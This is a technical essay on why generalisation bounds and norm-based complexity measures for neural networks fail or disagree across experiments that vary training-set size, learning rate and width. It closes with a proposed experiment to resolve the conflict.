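On a new input, the signal adds $2mu\cdot 2u=4$ to the score for the correct label. The noise weights are independent of the noise in the new input, so they add a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation $32\sqrt{m/D}$. With $D=4{,}096\,m$, this is 0.5, so a mistake would require a deviation of eight standard deviations. The noise in a training input is one of the terms in $w_2$, so it also adds its squared length to the score. Reversing that noise while keeping the signal and label subtracts the same amount from the score instead.

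| Input | From the signal | From the noise | Score for the correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 4 | 0, give or take 0.5 | about 4 |
| Training | 4 | about 32 | about 36 |
| Training, noise reversed | 4 | about −32 | about −28 |

The classifier is therefore right on nearly all new inputs and wrong on every reversed training input. Normal noise is symmetric around zero, so the reversed training set is as likely as the real one.

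The rest of the proof adds up the probabilities of four events. If $\delta=0.1$, the guarantee may ignore 10% of training sets, so a random training set $S$ has at most a 10% chance of being ignored, and so does its reversed version. The classifier trained on $S$ has at most a 10% chance of a test error above some small $\epsilon$, and at most a 10% chance of getting any part of the reversed set right. At least 60% of draws therefore avoid all four events. For each of these draws, the class contains a classifier whose error is at most $\epsilon$ on unseen data and 100% on a set that the guarantee has to cover. The bound is then at least $1-\epsilon$, which is close to the trivial value of 1. The argument works for any $\delta$ below a quarter, provided $D$ is large enough.

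The usual norm-based bound for linear classifiers fails here in a way that resembles the MNIST measurements. The squared length of the weights is about $4m+32m=36m$, so the length is about $6\sqrt m$. The bound is proportional to this length divided by the margin and by $\sqrt m$, so the factors of $\sqrt m$ cancel and more data do not improve the bound.

Nagarajan and Kolter tested whether a trained neural network behaves like this, using two classes of points in 1,000 dimensions, one on a sphere of radius 1 and the other on a sphere of radius 1.1. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 100,000 ReLU units on $m$ points, with $m$ ranging from about 4,000 to 65,000, and its test error fell roughly as $m^{-0.5}$. They then moved every training point to the other sphere and switched its label to match, and the network misclassified all the moved points. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture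 that deep networks learn a boundary that is simple overall but has tiny irregularities around the training data. These irregularities hardly affect test error, but they make a guarantee that must hold for the whole class of networks useless.

### Why training set size is the easy test

Dziugaite and colleagues divided every measure by the training set size $m$, which partly explains why most measures passed their training-set-size test even if norms grow with the training set. Between their smallest and largest training sets, of 6,250 and 50,000 images, $m$ grows eightfold, so a measure of the form $\sqrt{C/m}$ falls unless $C$ grows at least eightfold.

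When the measure uses the parameter count, which doesn't change, it falls by a factor of $\sqrt8$, or about 2.8. When it uses the squared distance from initialisation, the distance would have to grow more than 2.8-fold to reverse the ranking. At the $m^{0.4}$ growth rate from the MNIST experiment, the distance grows 2.3-fold, so the measure still falls, by about 19%. The test error in that experiment fell by 59%, so a measure can rank training set sizes correctly while missing most of the improvement.

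Measures that multiply layer norms together leave much less room for those norms to grow. If the norm of each of $d$ layers grows by a factor of $g$, the product of squared norms grows by a factor of $g^{2d}$. The networks had two to six blocks of three convolutional layers each, so $d$ was between 6 and 18.

| Convolutional layers | Growth per layer that cancels an eightfold increase in data | Growth per layer that cancels a doubling |
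|---|---|---|
| 6 | 19% | 6% |
| 18 | 6% | 2% |

The products of Frobenius norms failed mostly in the shallowest and narrowest networks, although this arithmetic alone would make such products fail most often in the deepest ones. The norms in those small networks must have increased much faster with training set size than the norms in the larger ones.

Nagarajan and Kolter give a reason narrow networks would show this. In a wide network, the random starting weights make up most of the Frobenius norm and hide what training adds. The norm begins to grow visibly only when the training examples far outnumber the units in a layer. At width 256, it grew as $m^{0.42}$ once there were more than 8,192 examples. A shallow network may also have to change each layer more to fit the same data, although neither paper tested this.

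When the learning rate or width varies instead, both networks in a comparison have the same $m$, so the ranking depends on $C$ alone. The distance from initialisation can more than double as the training set grows and still rank the networks correctly, but if a higher learning rate reduces the generalisation gap and increases the distance by even 1%, the ranking is wrong.

### When a norm levels off

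Whether a norm grows with the data also depends on which norm it is. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Closed-form $\ell_r$ norm scaling with data for overparameterized linear regression*, worked this out for linear models with more features than examples. They consider the family of norms

$$\|w\|_r=\Big(\sum_j|w_j|^r\Big)^{1/r},$$

which includes the sum of the absolute weights ($r=1$) and the ordinary length ($r=2$). Many weight vectors fit the training data exactly, and they assume that training picks the one with the smallest $\|w\|_p$ for some $p$ above 1 and at most 2. A $p$ near 1 concentrates the weight on a few features, and a $p$ near 2 spreads it out. They then ask how $\|w\|_r$ changes with the number of examples $n$, for each $r$ between 1 and $p$.

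With few examples, chance correlations between the labels and the many irrelevant features outweigh the real signal. The solution spreads its weight over those features, and the norms grow roughly as $\sqrt n$. Dividing by the square root of the training set size, as Dziugaite and colleagues do, would leave such a norm constant. Beyond a certain number of examples, which Zhang and Louis call the elbow, the signal dominates. Norms with $r$ above $2(p-1)$ then level off, and those with a smaller $r$ keep growing as

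$$n^{\,\frac1r-\frac{1}{2(p-1)}} .$$

If $p=1.75$, the threshold is 1.5. Past the elbow, the norm of the weights with $r=1.75$ levels off, but the sum of the same weights' absolute values grows as $n^{1/3}$, so it doubles when there is eight times as much data. In one of their experiments, with $p=1.5$ and 50,000 features of which only one mattered, the elbow came at about 1,400 examples. Spreading the signal over 50 features moved the elbow later, and with $p=1.9$ the norms kept growing throughout the range they tested.

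The learning rate can also move the elbow. Zhang and Louis trained diagonal linear networks, which Matveev and colleagues had solved by hand, from small starting weights that favour solutions with few large weights. With noiseless labels, the learning rate hardly affected the norm. With the noisiest labels, the norm rose throughout the range of training set sizes at a learning rate of 0.1, but at 0.001 it rose briefly and then settled back towards a constant level. They suggest that noise from larger steps pushes weight onto irrelevant features. This may help explain why the learning rate changed how ResNet-50's path norm varied with training set size, but the theory covers only linear regression with squared error and normally distributed inputs.

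### Objections to the argument

Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that uniform convergence might still work when training includes explicit regularisation such as weight decay. Jiang and colleagues varied weight decay, so the argument applies more directly to the experiment of Dziugaite and colleagues, who used none.

The result also covers only two-sided guarantees, which limit how far training and test error can differ in either direction. On the reversed data set, the classifier's error is far higher than its error on unseen data, which is harmless because overfitting produces the opposite gap. The argument therefore doesn't apply to a guarantee that limits only how far test error can exceed training error. Nagarajan and Kolter reply that existing techniques bound both directions, and they extend their result to PAC-Bayes bounds, which theorists usually present as one-sided.

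Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, accept that the technique can fail for the learned classifier and apply it to a substitute instead. For any classifier $Q$ that stands in for the learned one $h$,

$$L(h)-\hat L_S(h)=\big[L(h)-L(Q)\big]+\big[L(Q)-\hat L_S(Q)\big]+\big[\hat L_S(Q)-\hat L_S(h)\big].$$

Uniform convergence is needed only for the middle term. The other two terms compare $h$ with $Q$, one on unseen data and one on the training data, and other methods can handle them.

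They try this on linear regression with more features than examples and noisy labels. The learned predictor is the shortest weight vector that fits the labels exactly, and uniform convergence gives no useful bound for any class that contains it with probability above two thirds. They substitute the shortest vector that fits the same inputs with the noise removed from the labels. Uniform convergence works for this substitute under suitable conditions on the inputs, and the three terms together give a good bound on the original predictor's error. The technique can therefore be part of an explanation. But the substitute depends on noise-free labels, which nobody has for real data, so the proof doesn't provide a number that could be used to rank trained networks.

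A vacuous bound may still rank networks correctly, as a bound based on parameter count does when training set size varies. Nagarajan and Kolter's theorem shows that the guarantee must be at least $1-\epsilon$, but it does not determine the order of the values above that level. Their evidence that norm-based measures get the order wrong comes from measurements.

### Learning rate and width

This view fits some of what Jiang and colleagues found when they changed the learning rate. If noisy updates add to the weights without harming predictions, the distance from initialisation should rise as the generalisation gap shrinks, as it did when they varied the learning rate or dropout. But Nagarajan and Kolter varied the batch size, not the learning rate. Noise from small batches can't be the whole cause, because Matveev and colleagues saw norms rise with the learning rate in full-batch training,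 which has no such noise.

The linear example also does not show why a higher learning rate would improve generalisation. Its weights start at zero, so a higher rate only makes the weight vector longer and does not change any prediction.

The number of noise dimensions $D$ is the example's closest parallel to width. Quadrupling $D$ halves the random part of the score on new inputs, so the classifier makes even fewer mistakes. The length of the weight vector stays at about $6\sqrt m$, the number of weights almost quadruples, and the uniform convergence bound still guarantees almost nothing. Wider networks also tend to do better despite having more weights, but Nagarajan and Kolter warn that they did not design the example to model wide networks.

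Their findings on real networks fit the width results less well. They cite earlier work in which the Frobenius norm grows with width at least as fast as $\sqrt h$, while the distance from initialisation stays constant or even falls. The distance should therefore predict the effect of width better than the Frobenius norm does, but the two scored almost the same in the experiment of Jiang and colleagues. Weight decay might explain this, because shrinking the starting weights adds to the distance from initialisation, and those weights have a larger total norm in a wider network.

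## Why the two large experiments disagree about norms and the learning rate

In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, the distance from initialisation and the spectral bound ranked most networks backwards when the learning rate changed, while sharpness ranked most of them correctly. Dziugaite and colleagues trained the same type of network and report that norm-based measures did better than the others when the learning rate changed. They list reasons why the two sets of results might differ, but their example concerns depth, and they do not discuss the conflict over learning rate. The conflict probably arises partly because the label "norm-based" covers measures that behave in opposite ways, and partly because the two groups trained their networks differently, although neither group tried the other's training method.

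### Which norms the claim covers

Dziugaite and colleagues do not say which norms they mean, but they list all 24 measures they tested. Leaving aside the PAC-Bayes measures, 16 of the 24 consist of norms, sometimes divided by the margin. Jiang and colleagues scored the same 16 quantities or close equivalents, and on CIFAR-10 half had positive scores for learning rate and half had negative ones.

| Norm-based measures | Number | Learning-rate score in the earlier experiment |
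|---|---|---|
| Products of spectral norms, with and without margins and further terms | 6 | −0.722 to −0.665 |
| Distance from initialisation, in Frobenius and in spectral norm | 2 | −0.718 and −0.568 |
| Path norm, with and without the margin | 2 | 0.148 and 0.216 |
| Frobenius norm of the whole network | 1 | 0.174 |
| Products of Frobenius norms, with and without the margin | 4 | 0.538 to 0.598 |
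| Ratio of Frobenius to spectral norms | 1 | 0.744 |

If the claim refers mainly to the last four rows, the two experiments hardly conflict. Some evidence suggests that the path norm, at least, belongs to the successful group. Dziugaite and colleagues say that, on average over all hyperparameters, the path norm did well and the spectral measures did poorly, as in the earlier experiment. In their test of how well measures predict the size of the generalisation gap, the path norm and some PAC-Bayes measures were again among the best. Zhang and Louis also found a far lower path norm at a learning rate of 0.1 than at 0.001. The evidence about spectral measures is weaker, because their poor average could come mostly from depth, on which the product of spectral norms had scored −0.909 in the earlier experiment.

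The norms were compared with the parameter count, the inverse margin and six PAC-Bayes measures. The comparison left out worst-case sharpness measures, which search for the most harmful small change to the weights. Several of these had scored above 0.7 on learning rate in the earlier experiment. The claim that norms did better than the rest therefore does not cover worst-case sharpness.

### What the learning-rate scores record

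Jiang and colleagues also scored a rule that ignores the trained weights and predicts that, of two networks, the one with the higher learning rate has the smaller gap. It scored 0.733 on CIFAR-10, ranking about 87% of pairs correctly, and 0.642 on SVHN. Any measure that always fell as the learning rate rose would get these same scores, and one that always rose would get their negatives.

The distance from initialisation scored −0.718 and −0.627, and the sharpness bound scored 0.716 and 0.633. In absolute value, these are close to the scores of a measure that copies the learning rate. The simplest explanation is that the distance almost always rose with the learning rate and sharpness almost always fell. If a higher learning rate also shrank the generalisation gap in the experiment of Dziugaite and colleagues, we need to explain why a norm would rise with the learning rate in one experiment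 and fall, or at least not rise, in the other.

### Differences in scoring

The distance from initialisation has a learning-rate score of −0.718, which corresponds to an average sign-error of 0.86. A measure's worst-case sign-error can't be lower than its average, so worst-case scoring on the same networks would have given an error of at least 0.86.

Judging measures by their worst case instead of their average could change the order of two measures. For example, a PAC-Bayes measure that fails completely in 5% of environments and is right in the rest has a lower average error than a norm that is wrong for 40% of pairs in every environment, but a higher worst-case error. Finding that the norm does better in the worst case would therefore not contradict the earlier experiment.

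Dziugaite and colleagues plot the mean, the 90th percentile and the maximum of each measure's sign-errors, but they don't specify which of these their claim about norms refers to. The parameter count doesn't change with the learning rate, so by their formula its sign-error is exactly 0.5 in every learning-rate environment. To beat it on the maximum, a norm would have to stay below 0.5 in every one of up to 2,000 pairs of settings. They would probably have discussed such a remarkable result, so the claim more likely refers to the mean or the 90th percentile, though this is an inference.

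The two groups also treated noise in the test error differently. Jiang and colleagues kept every pair of networks, whereas Dziugaite and colleagues kept a pair of runs only if

$$\left(1-2e^{-n\Delta^2/2}\right)^2>\tfrac12 ,$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two estimated gaps and $n$ is the number of test images. The left-hand side is a lower bound on the probability that the test images put the two runs in the right order. With 10,000 test images, the difference has to be at least about two percentage points. Pairs just above this limit get almost no weight, and pairs three points apart get about 90% of the maximum.

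Keeping noisy pairs pulls a score towards zero. If 30% of pairs were in random order and the measure ranked all the others backwards, its score would be −0.7 instead of −1. Noise can therefore hide a relationship but can't turn a correct ranking into a strongly negative score. Dziugaite and colleagues checked this by scoring their networks with and without the filter. Over all hyperparameters together, filtering lowered the mean sign-error for many measures but left the maximum unchanged. Filtering also selects environments where the learning rate strongly affects the gap, and a norm could behave differently there.

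Pooling the two image data sets cannot explain the disagreement. When the learning rate varies, both networks in a pair are trained on the same data set, so pooling only combines the results of separate comparisons. In the earlier experiment, the distance from initialisation scored well below zero on both data sets, so averaging the two scores could not make the result positive.

### Differences in training

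The earlier experiment varied the optimiser, dropout and weight decay, while the later one used momentum SGD without dropout or weight decay. Dziugaite and colleagues suggest that dropout in particular may have changed how the measures respond to other hyperparameters, since most networks in the earlier experiment used dropout.

The published averages limit how much any one of these differences can explain. The learning-rate score of −0.718 is the mean of three scores, one for each level of dropout, and none of these can be below −1. Even if the distance from initialisation had ranked every pair backwards in the networks with dropout, its score in the networks without dropout would be

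$$3\times(-0.718)+2=-0.154 .$$

That is the highest value it could have had, ignoring the few networks that never reached the target loss. The distance therefore ranked more pairs wrongly than correctly even without dropout. The same calculation applies to the networks without weight decay and to those trained with momentum SGD, so none of these differences alone accounts for the failure. It also applies to the product of spectral norms, for which the highest possible value is −0.166.

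The three differences could still matter in combination. Only 27 of the 729 groups of networks behind each learning-rate score used momentum SGD without dropout or weight decay, as the later experiment did. Those 27 groups could have had almost any score without changing the average much.

Weight decay may help explain why different norms behaved differently in the earlier experiment. Without momentum, it multiplies the weights by $1-\eta\lambda$ at each step, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay. With $\lambda=0.0005$, 10,000 steps shrink the weights by about 5% at a learning rate of 0.01 and by about 39% at 0.1, if nothing else changes them. This shrinkage lowers the Frobenius norm more at a higher learning rate, but it also erases more of the starting weights, which increases the distance from initialisation. This would push the two scores in opposite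 directions, as observed. But it would also mean that removing weight decay makes the Frobenius norm a worse predictor, so it can't explain why norms did well in the later experiment, which used no weight decay.

The experiments differ most clearly in their learning rates, whose ranges for momentum SGD overlap only at 0.01. Jiang and colleagues also cut the rate to a tenth after 60,000 steps and again after 90,000, while Dziugaite and colleagues kept it constant. With 50,000 training images, the first cut came after about 38 passes through the data at a batch size of 32 and about 154 passes at 128. Runs that lasted longer finished with a lower rate than they started with. This would weaken the link between the starting rate and the final weights, but the strong scores for distance and sharpness show that it weakened little.

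No experiment isolates the effect of the learning-rate range on these measures. This gap matters because the explanations in the preceding sections predict different effects.

### What the three explanations predict

The table shows how norms should change under each explanation as the learning rate rises. If the generalisation gap shrinks as this happens, a norm predicts the direction of that change correctly only if it also falls. The predictions in the table are inferences, because none of the work behind the explanations reproduced either experiment.

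| Explanation | Rates from 0.01 to 0.1, often with dropout or weight decay | Rates from 0.001 to 0.01, with neither |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling of the weights | Norms of the raw weights rise | Norms of the raw weights rise, with no decay to hold them back |
| Trade-off between norm and sharpness | Norms rise | Norms stay level below the critical rate, may dip just above it, then rise |
| Noise that pushes weights away from their start | Distance from initialisation rises | Distance rises, but less |

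Rescaling should change norms in the same direction in both experiments. In a scale-invariant network without weight decay, the squared length of the weights is roughly proportional to $\eta\sqrt{t}$ after $t$ steps. Matveev and colleagues found that, below the critical learning rate, the number of steps needed to reach a given loss falls roughly as $1/\eta$. The squared length would then grow as $\sqrt{\eta}$, or about threefold for a tenfold higher rate. Above the critical rate, the number of steps falls more slowly, so the growth would be larger. Both groups merged their normalisation layers into the weights, which should remove much of this growth. Neither the growth nor its removal explains why norms fell in one experiment and rose in the other.

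The earlier experiment gives some support to the noise explanation. Smaller batches, like higher learning rates, make training noisier and usually reduce the gap. The distance from initialisation scored −0.317 when the batch size changed, so it again tended to move the wrong way. However, the rule of thumb that smaller batches give smaller gaps scored 0.652, so the distance followed batch size much less closely than the learning rate. This suggests that the learning rate affects the weights in some way besides adding noise, although the batch sizes covered only a fourfold range. With lower rates and no dropout, the distance should grow less, which could weaken a strongly negative score but would not make it a good one.

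The trade-off between norm and sharpness is the only explanation in which whether the norm rises or falls with the learning rate depends on the range of rates. Matveev and colleagues report that, in some settings, the norm falls just above the critical rate before rising. They saw both the fall and the later rise in networks wider and deeper than their basic one. If the rates from 0.001 to 0.01 lay mostly in this dip, norms would fall as the gap shrank and would rank networks correctly. If the rates from 0.01 to 0.1 lay beyond it, norms would rise as the gap shrank and would rank networks backwards.

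The two ranges of learning rates may not fall on those sides of the critical rate. For the 19-layer network of Cohen and colleagues, the critical rate would be about 0.0017 under full-batch training with momentum of 0.9, which is inside the range of the later experiment. But small batches lower the cap on sharpness and could move the critical rate below 0.001. The two large experiments also used different architectures, and three quarters of the settings in the later one used fewer than 50,000 images.

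The trade-off does not fit all the norms either. Matveev and colleagues measured each layer of their fully connected networks separately and found that every layer's norm rose with the learning rate, the input layer's most. A product of Frobenius norms would then rise too and should rank networks backwards, but it scored 0.538 in the experiment of Jiang and colleagues. Convolutional networks may behave differently, since Matveev and colleagues found that their norms levelled off more at high rates. Weight decay and merged normalisation layers could also change the result.

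### An experiment that would settle it

Part of this question can be answered without new training, using the data that Dziugaite and colleagues released. These data are enough to calculate each norm's mean and worst-case sign-error for changes in learning rate, and to check whether each norm rises or falls between learning rates of 0.001 and 0.01. If the distance from initialisation and the spectral products rise over that range and rank networks backwards, the two experiments disagree only about which measures to call "norm-based".

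If they do rank networks correctly, the next step would be to train one set of networks under both recipes. A suitable design would use the shared architecture and momentum SGD, with a constant batch size and no cuts to the learning rate. It would need:

- 11 learning rates, two of them below 0.001 and nine spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.001 to 0.1;
- dropout and weight decay, each switched on and off, which gives four combinations;
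- two widths, two depths and two data sets;
- ten random seeds for each setting.

This comes to 3,520 runs, about a third of the number in either large experiment. The lowest learning rates would take a lot of computation, because the number of steps grows as the rate falls. They are still necessary, because calculating the critical rate from gradient flow would take even more computation for networks of this size, and small batches shift the critical rate anyway. A range of low rates over which norm and sharpness stay level would locate the critical rate directly.

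Every run would stop at the same loss, measured on the whole training set. The experimenters would record the norms before and after merging the normalisation layers, along with the largest curvature of the loss and how much disturbance the network tolerates. They would then score all the measures by both methods, with and without the noise filter.

If the trade-off explanation is right, then in networks trained without dropout or weight decay, the distance from initialisation will score near zero or positive at low learning rates and strongly negative at high ones, while sharpness will keep falling above the critical rate. If the score changes this way only when dropout or weight decay is switched on, the training recipe matters more than the range of learning rates. If the norms rise before merging but not after, rescaling is responsible. If norms come out ahead under one scoring method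 and behind under the other, for the same networks and learning rates, the scoring method causes the disagreement.

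## Whether width changes leave anything to predict

When width varied, every measure Dziugaite and colleagues tested had a worst-case sign-error close to 1. They attribute this more to the task than to the measures. All their networks had far more weights than they needed, and going from 200 to 400 filters changed the generalisation gap very little. Only 328 of the 4,000 width environments passed their noise filter. Other researchers think the measures mishandle width, because many norms grow with width for reasons unrelated to what the network has learned. The two views are compatible, and there is some evidence for each.

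### What the noise filter removes

The filter keeps a pair of runs only if the two gaps estimated from the test images are guaranteed to have a better than one-half chance of being in the right order. The guarantee comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the probability that an average of independent observations falls far from its expected value. If the two estimated gaps differ by $\Delta$ and each is within $\Delta/2$ of its true value, their order must be right. The inequality limits the chance that either estimate is off by more than $\Delta/2$.

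The inequality is cautious because it holds for any error rate. The last column of the table gives a rougher but more realistic figure, the chance that a test on 10,000 images would rank two networks correctly if their true error rates were near 15% and differed by the amount shown. This figure treats the two networks' test errors as independent.

| Difference in gap | Guaranteed chance of the right order | Filter | Realistic chance |
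|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | none | drops the pair | 98% |
| 1.5 points | 12% | drops the pair | over 99% |
| 2 points | 53% | keeps it, with little weight | over 99.9% |
| 3 points | 96% | keeps it, with high weight | nearly 100% |

The cut-off lies at 1.96 points. The filter therefore removes many pairs whose order the test images would almost certainly get right.

A second step removes whole environments. Each has 100 pairs of runs, and each pair has a weight that grows as its guaranteed chance rises above one half. Dziugaite and colleagues calculate an effective number of pairs by squaring the sum of the weights and dividing by the sum of the squared weights. They discard an environment if this number is below 12. If ten pairs pass with equal weight, the effective number is 10, so they discard the environment. If one pair has a weight of 0.4 and twenty others have 0.02 each, the effective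 number is only 3.8, because one pair has half the total weight.

The figure of 4,000 counts every comparison in both directions. Five widths form ten pairs, and the other hyperparameters have 200 combinations, which makes 2,000 distinct comparisons, of which 164 survived. In the other 92%, the gap probably changed by less than about two points in most cases, so there may still have been a small change to predict.

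### Ranking networks by the hyperparameter alone

Jiang and colleagues did not filter, but they also scored a ranking of networks by the hyperparameter alone, which shows how much there was to predict. This canonical ordering assumes that the wider network, or the one with the higher learning rate, has the smaller generalisation gap. On CIFAR-10 it scored 0.733 for learning rate but only 0.171 for width, and on SVHN it scored 0.642 and 0.048. Of the seven hyperparameters, only the optimiser scored lower than width, at −0.055 on CIFAR-10.

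A score of 0.171 means that the wider network had the smaller gap in about 59% of pairs, and 0.048 means 52%. For learning rate, the expected order held in more than 80% of pairs on both data sets. The gap therefore followed a strong, consistent trend when the learning rate changed, but the distance from initialisation and the spectral bound moved in the opposite direction, so a missing signal can't explain those failures.

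The same baseline limits what the width scores can show. A measure that always rises with width scores −0.171 and one with no relation to the gap scores about 0, so a measure that gets width exactly backwards scores only slightly worse than one that guesses.

The gap can still vary with width even if the trend is weak. Jiang and colleagues also scored the true gap with random noise added, and these scores can be used to estimate roughly how far apart the gaps were. With noise of one percentage point, this measure scored 0.736 for learning rate and 0.502 for width. If all the differences were equal, these scores would correspond to gaps about 1.6 points apart for learning rate and 1 point apart for width. The gap therefore did differ between networks of different widths, though some of that difference must be chance variation between runs.

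Jiang and colleagues found that sharpness, with the disturbance scaled to each weight, also tracked part of the change in the generalisation gap with width. It scored 0.269 for width on CIFAR-10 and 0.268 on SVHN. Each score averages over about 729 groups of three networks, so a measure unrelated to the gap should score within about 0.05 of zero. Sharpness therefore beat chance by a wide margin even on SVHN, where width itself predicted almost nothing. This is the best evidence against the view that width changes leave nothing to predict, although a score of 0.27 still means that more than a third of the pairs were in the wrong order.

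### Norms that grow before training starts

The case against the measures begins with the random starting weights. The usual schemes give each weight a variance of $c/n_{\text{in}}$, where $n_{\text{in}}$ is the number of inputs to the unit and $c$ is a constant. This keeps the size of the signals steady as networks get wider. A layer with $n_{\text{out}}$ units has $n_{\text{in}}n_{\text{out}}$ weights, so its expected squared Frobenius norm is

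$$\mathbb{E}\,\|W\|_F^2=n_{\text{in}}\,n_{\text{out}}\cdot\frac{c}{n_{\text{in}}}=c\,n_{\text{out}} .$$

Doubling the width doubles the squared Frobenius norm of each variable-width layer at initialisation, which multiplies the norm by $\sqrt2$. In a network with six such layers, the product of the Frobenius norms grows by a factor of $(\sqrt2)^6=8$. The smallest networks in the study by Dziugaite and colleagues had six convolutional layers of variable width, and the largest had 18, which gives a factor of 512. This growth does not depend on the data, because it is present before training.

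Merging the normalisation layers into the weights should not stop a layer's total squared weight from growing with width. Normalisation fixes the typical size of each unit's output. At the start of training, producing an output of that size takes about the same total squared weight per unit at any width, and a wider layer has more units.

Other measures respond quite differently to the same change. The table shows the results of the same reasoning for these measures when six layers double in width, alongside the CIFAR-10 width scores from Jiang and colleagues' experiment.

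| Measure | Effect of doubling the width, before training | Width score, after training |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | about 4 times as large | −0.171 |
| Frobenius norm | 1.4 times as large | −0.170 |
| Product of Frobenius norms | 8 times as large | −0.101 |
| Product of spectral norms | at most 1.4 times as large | −0.218 |
| Distance from initialisation | zero at both widths | −0.166 |
| Path norm | unchanged | 0.178 |

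The path norm stays the same as width grows because each unit adds up more incoming routes, each proportionally weaker. It is also the only measure here with a positive score, which suggests that part of its advantage on width comes from not changing with width itself.

The other rows show that the starting weights can't fully explain the scores. If the product of Frobenius norms always rose with width, it would score −0.171. Its actual score is −0.101, so it must have fallen in some groups of networks. The product of spectral norms hardly depends on width before training but had the worst score in the table, so its poor score must come from training.

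In *Towards Understanding the Role of Over-Parametrization in Generalization of Neural Networks*, Neyshabur, Li and colleagues (2018) trained networks with a single hidden layer on CIFAR-10 and measured how each layer changed as they added hidden units. Test error kept falling even after the networks were large enough to fit the training set completely. In the hidden layer, the spectral and Frobenius norms fell at first and then rose with width, the Frobenius norm faster, while the distance from initialisation fell. Training turned a hidden unit's weights nearly at right angles to their starting direction in small networks, but barely turned them in large ones. In the output layer, both the norm and the distance from initialisation fell slightly with width.

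Their explanation is that a very wide hidden layer already contains almost every useful feature by chance. Training then only needs to choose among these features through the output layer, so each hidden unit moves very little. The hidden layer's Frobenius norm grows with width because its random part grows, even though the learned part shrinks.

In those networks, the measures that existed in 2018 grew with width while the test error fell. Neyshabur and colleagues proved a bound that uses the hidden layer's distance from initialisation instead of its norm, and in their experiments the bound fell as width increased. It still contains a term that grows with the square root of the number of hidden units. They found this term small at the sizes they tested and thought it might be an artefact of the proof.

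These results differ from the large experiments in two ways. The networks behind these results had one hidden layer, and Jiang and colleagues used weight decay, which shrinks the starting weights, in two thirds of their runs. Dziugaite and colleagues used no weight decay, so the random part of each norm should have remained at the end of training in their experiments.

How much this matters depends on what the measure is for. The filtered sign-error does not penalise a measure that grows eightfold between two networks with equal gaps, because the filter drops the pair. If the measure is supposed to describe how complex a network is, that growth is a serious error, perhaps worse than misordering two networks whose gaps differ by two points. Dziugaite and colleagues' test of how well measures predict the size of the gap does penalise such errors.

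### Seven widths and a flat gap

In *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, Li and Xu (2026) trained fully connected networks with nine hidden layers on MNIST. The first two hidden layers always had 2,048 units, and the other seven shared a width that varied between networks from 64 to 4,096. They compared the spectral bound and the parameter count with a new measure, the Riemannian Dimension, which depends on both a layer's size and the number of directions its outputs use.

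| Width | Generalisation gap (points) | Spectral bound ($10^{15}$) | Parameters (millions) | Riemannian Dimension (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2.05 | 3.1 | 6.0 | 64.3 |
| 128 | 1.87 | 2.7 | 6.2 | 61.0 |
| 256 | 1.91 | 2.1 | 6.7 | 55.9 |
| 512 | 1.86 | 2.4 | 8.4 | 53.2 |
| 1,024 | 2.15 | 4.8 | 14.2 | 52.7 |
| 2,048 | 1.60 | 10.0 | 35.2 | 49.7 |
| 4,096 | 2.10 | 14.7 | 114.9 | 48.0 |

Li and Xu conclude that the new measure explains why larger networks generalise well, because it falls steadily as width grows, while the parameter count rises 19-fold. The wider networks also compressed their features more. Summed over the layers, the number of directions in use fell from 4,970 at width 64 to 3,908 at width 4,096.

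But the gap has no trend with width. The table allows 21 comparisons between two widths, and the wider network had the smaller gap in 11 of them. The Riemannian Dimension always predicts a smaller gap for the wider network, so it is right in those 11, and the parameter count is right in the other 10. The spectral bound, which Li and Xu criticise, is right in 13. The largest difference in the gap is 0.55 points, below the two-point cut-off, so the filter of Dziugaite and colleagues would have dropped all 21 comparisons. These comparisons are not enough to rank the three measures.

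The sizes of the changes are more informative. The gap stayed within about half a point, while the Riemannian Dimension fell by a quarter and the spectral bound varied sevenfold. A measure should stay level when the gap does, and the Riemannian Dimension came closest to doing so. However, its steady fall implied that wider networks would generalise better, which they did not.

*Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (2025) describes a similar sweep from width 100 to 1,000, using bounds that account for weight matrices being close to low rank. The bounds grew up to width 300, stayed roughly constant from 300 to 700, as the test error did, and then grew again and became less stable. A parameter-counting baseline rose linearly across the whole range. The bounds therefore matched the plateau in test error only at the middle widths.

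### Wider networks without gradient descent

Greater width may also make networks worse in a way that ordinary training hides. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) studied matrix factorisation, a simplified model in which the learner must recover a matrix from a limited number of linear measurements. The learner's answer is a product of weight matrices, whose inner dimension is the width. The paper compared gradient descent with "guess and check", which draws random weights until a draw fits the measurements.

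For activation functions with $\sigma(-a)=-\sigma(a)$, they proved that guess and check gets worse as width grows. In the limit of infinite width, weights that fit the measurements recover the rest of the matrix no better than weights drawn without using the data. With normally distributed weights, the advantage from fitting the measurements shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the width.

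Guess and check fails at large widths because the entries of a very wide random product behave like independent normal numbers, so fitting the measurements gives no information about the parts of the matrix they don't determine. In experiments on 5-by-5 matrices with 15 measurements, guess and check declined to chance level as width grew, while gradient descent from small starting weights did well at every width with linear and tanh activations. Gradient descent did less well with leaky ReLU, which the theorem does not cover.

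A bound over a class of networks has to allow for solutions that training would never choose. If the typical solution in the class gets worse with width, a measure that rises with width may be accurate for the class but wrong for the trained network. The size of the effect in practice is uncertain. Alexander and colleagues assume a fixed tolerance for fitting the data and do not specify their constants, and the formal guarantee for gradient descent that they rely on covers only two-layer linear networks.

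Experiments disagree about how width affects the typical solution. According to Alexander and colleagues, Chiang and colleagues reported in 2022 that widening a network improved the solutions found by random sampling. Peleg and Hein pointed to confounding factors in that experiment. Their own 2024 tests used two classes and at most 32 training images, and widening a network improved the solutions found by gradient descent but not those found by random sampling. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026), Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko used a sampling method from statistical physics to study training sets of up to 600 images in ten classes. In their networks, which had only +1 or −1 as weights, the advantage of gradient descent over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew. Results from very small training sets may therefore exaggerate how much good generalisation depends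 on gradient descent.

### What a wider range of widths would need

One reviewer of the paper by Dziugaite and colleagues asked whether a broader range of widths would avoid the problem, and another asked how the measures would do on larger data sets such as ImageNet. Both suggestions are sensible, but a broad range isn't enough. In the MNIST sweep, Li and Xu varied the width 64-fold, yet even their narrowest network had about 100 weights per training image and was already on the plateau.

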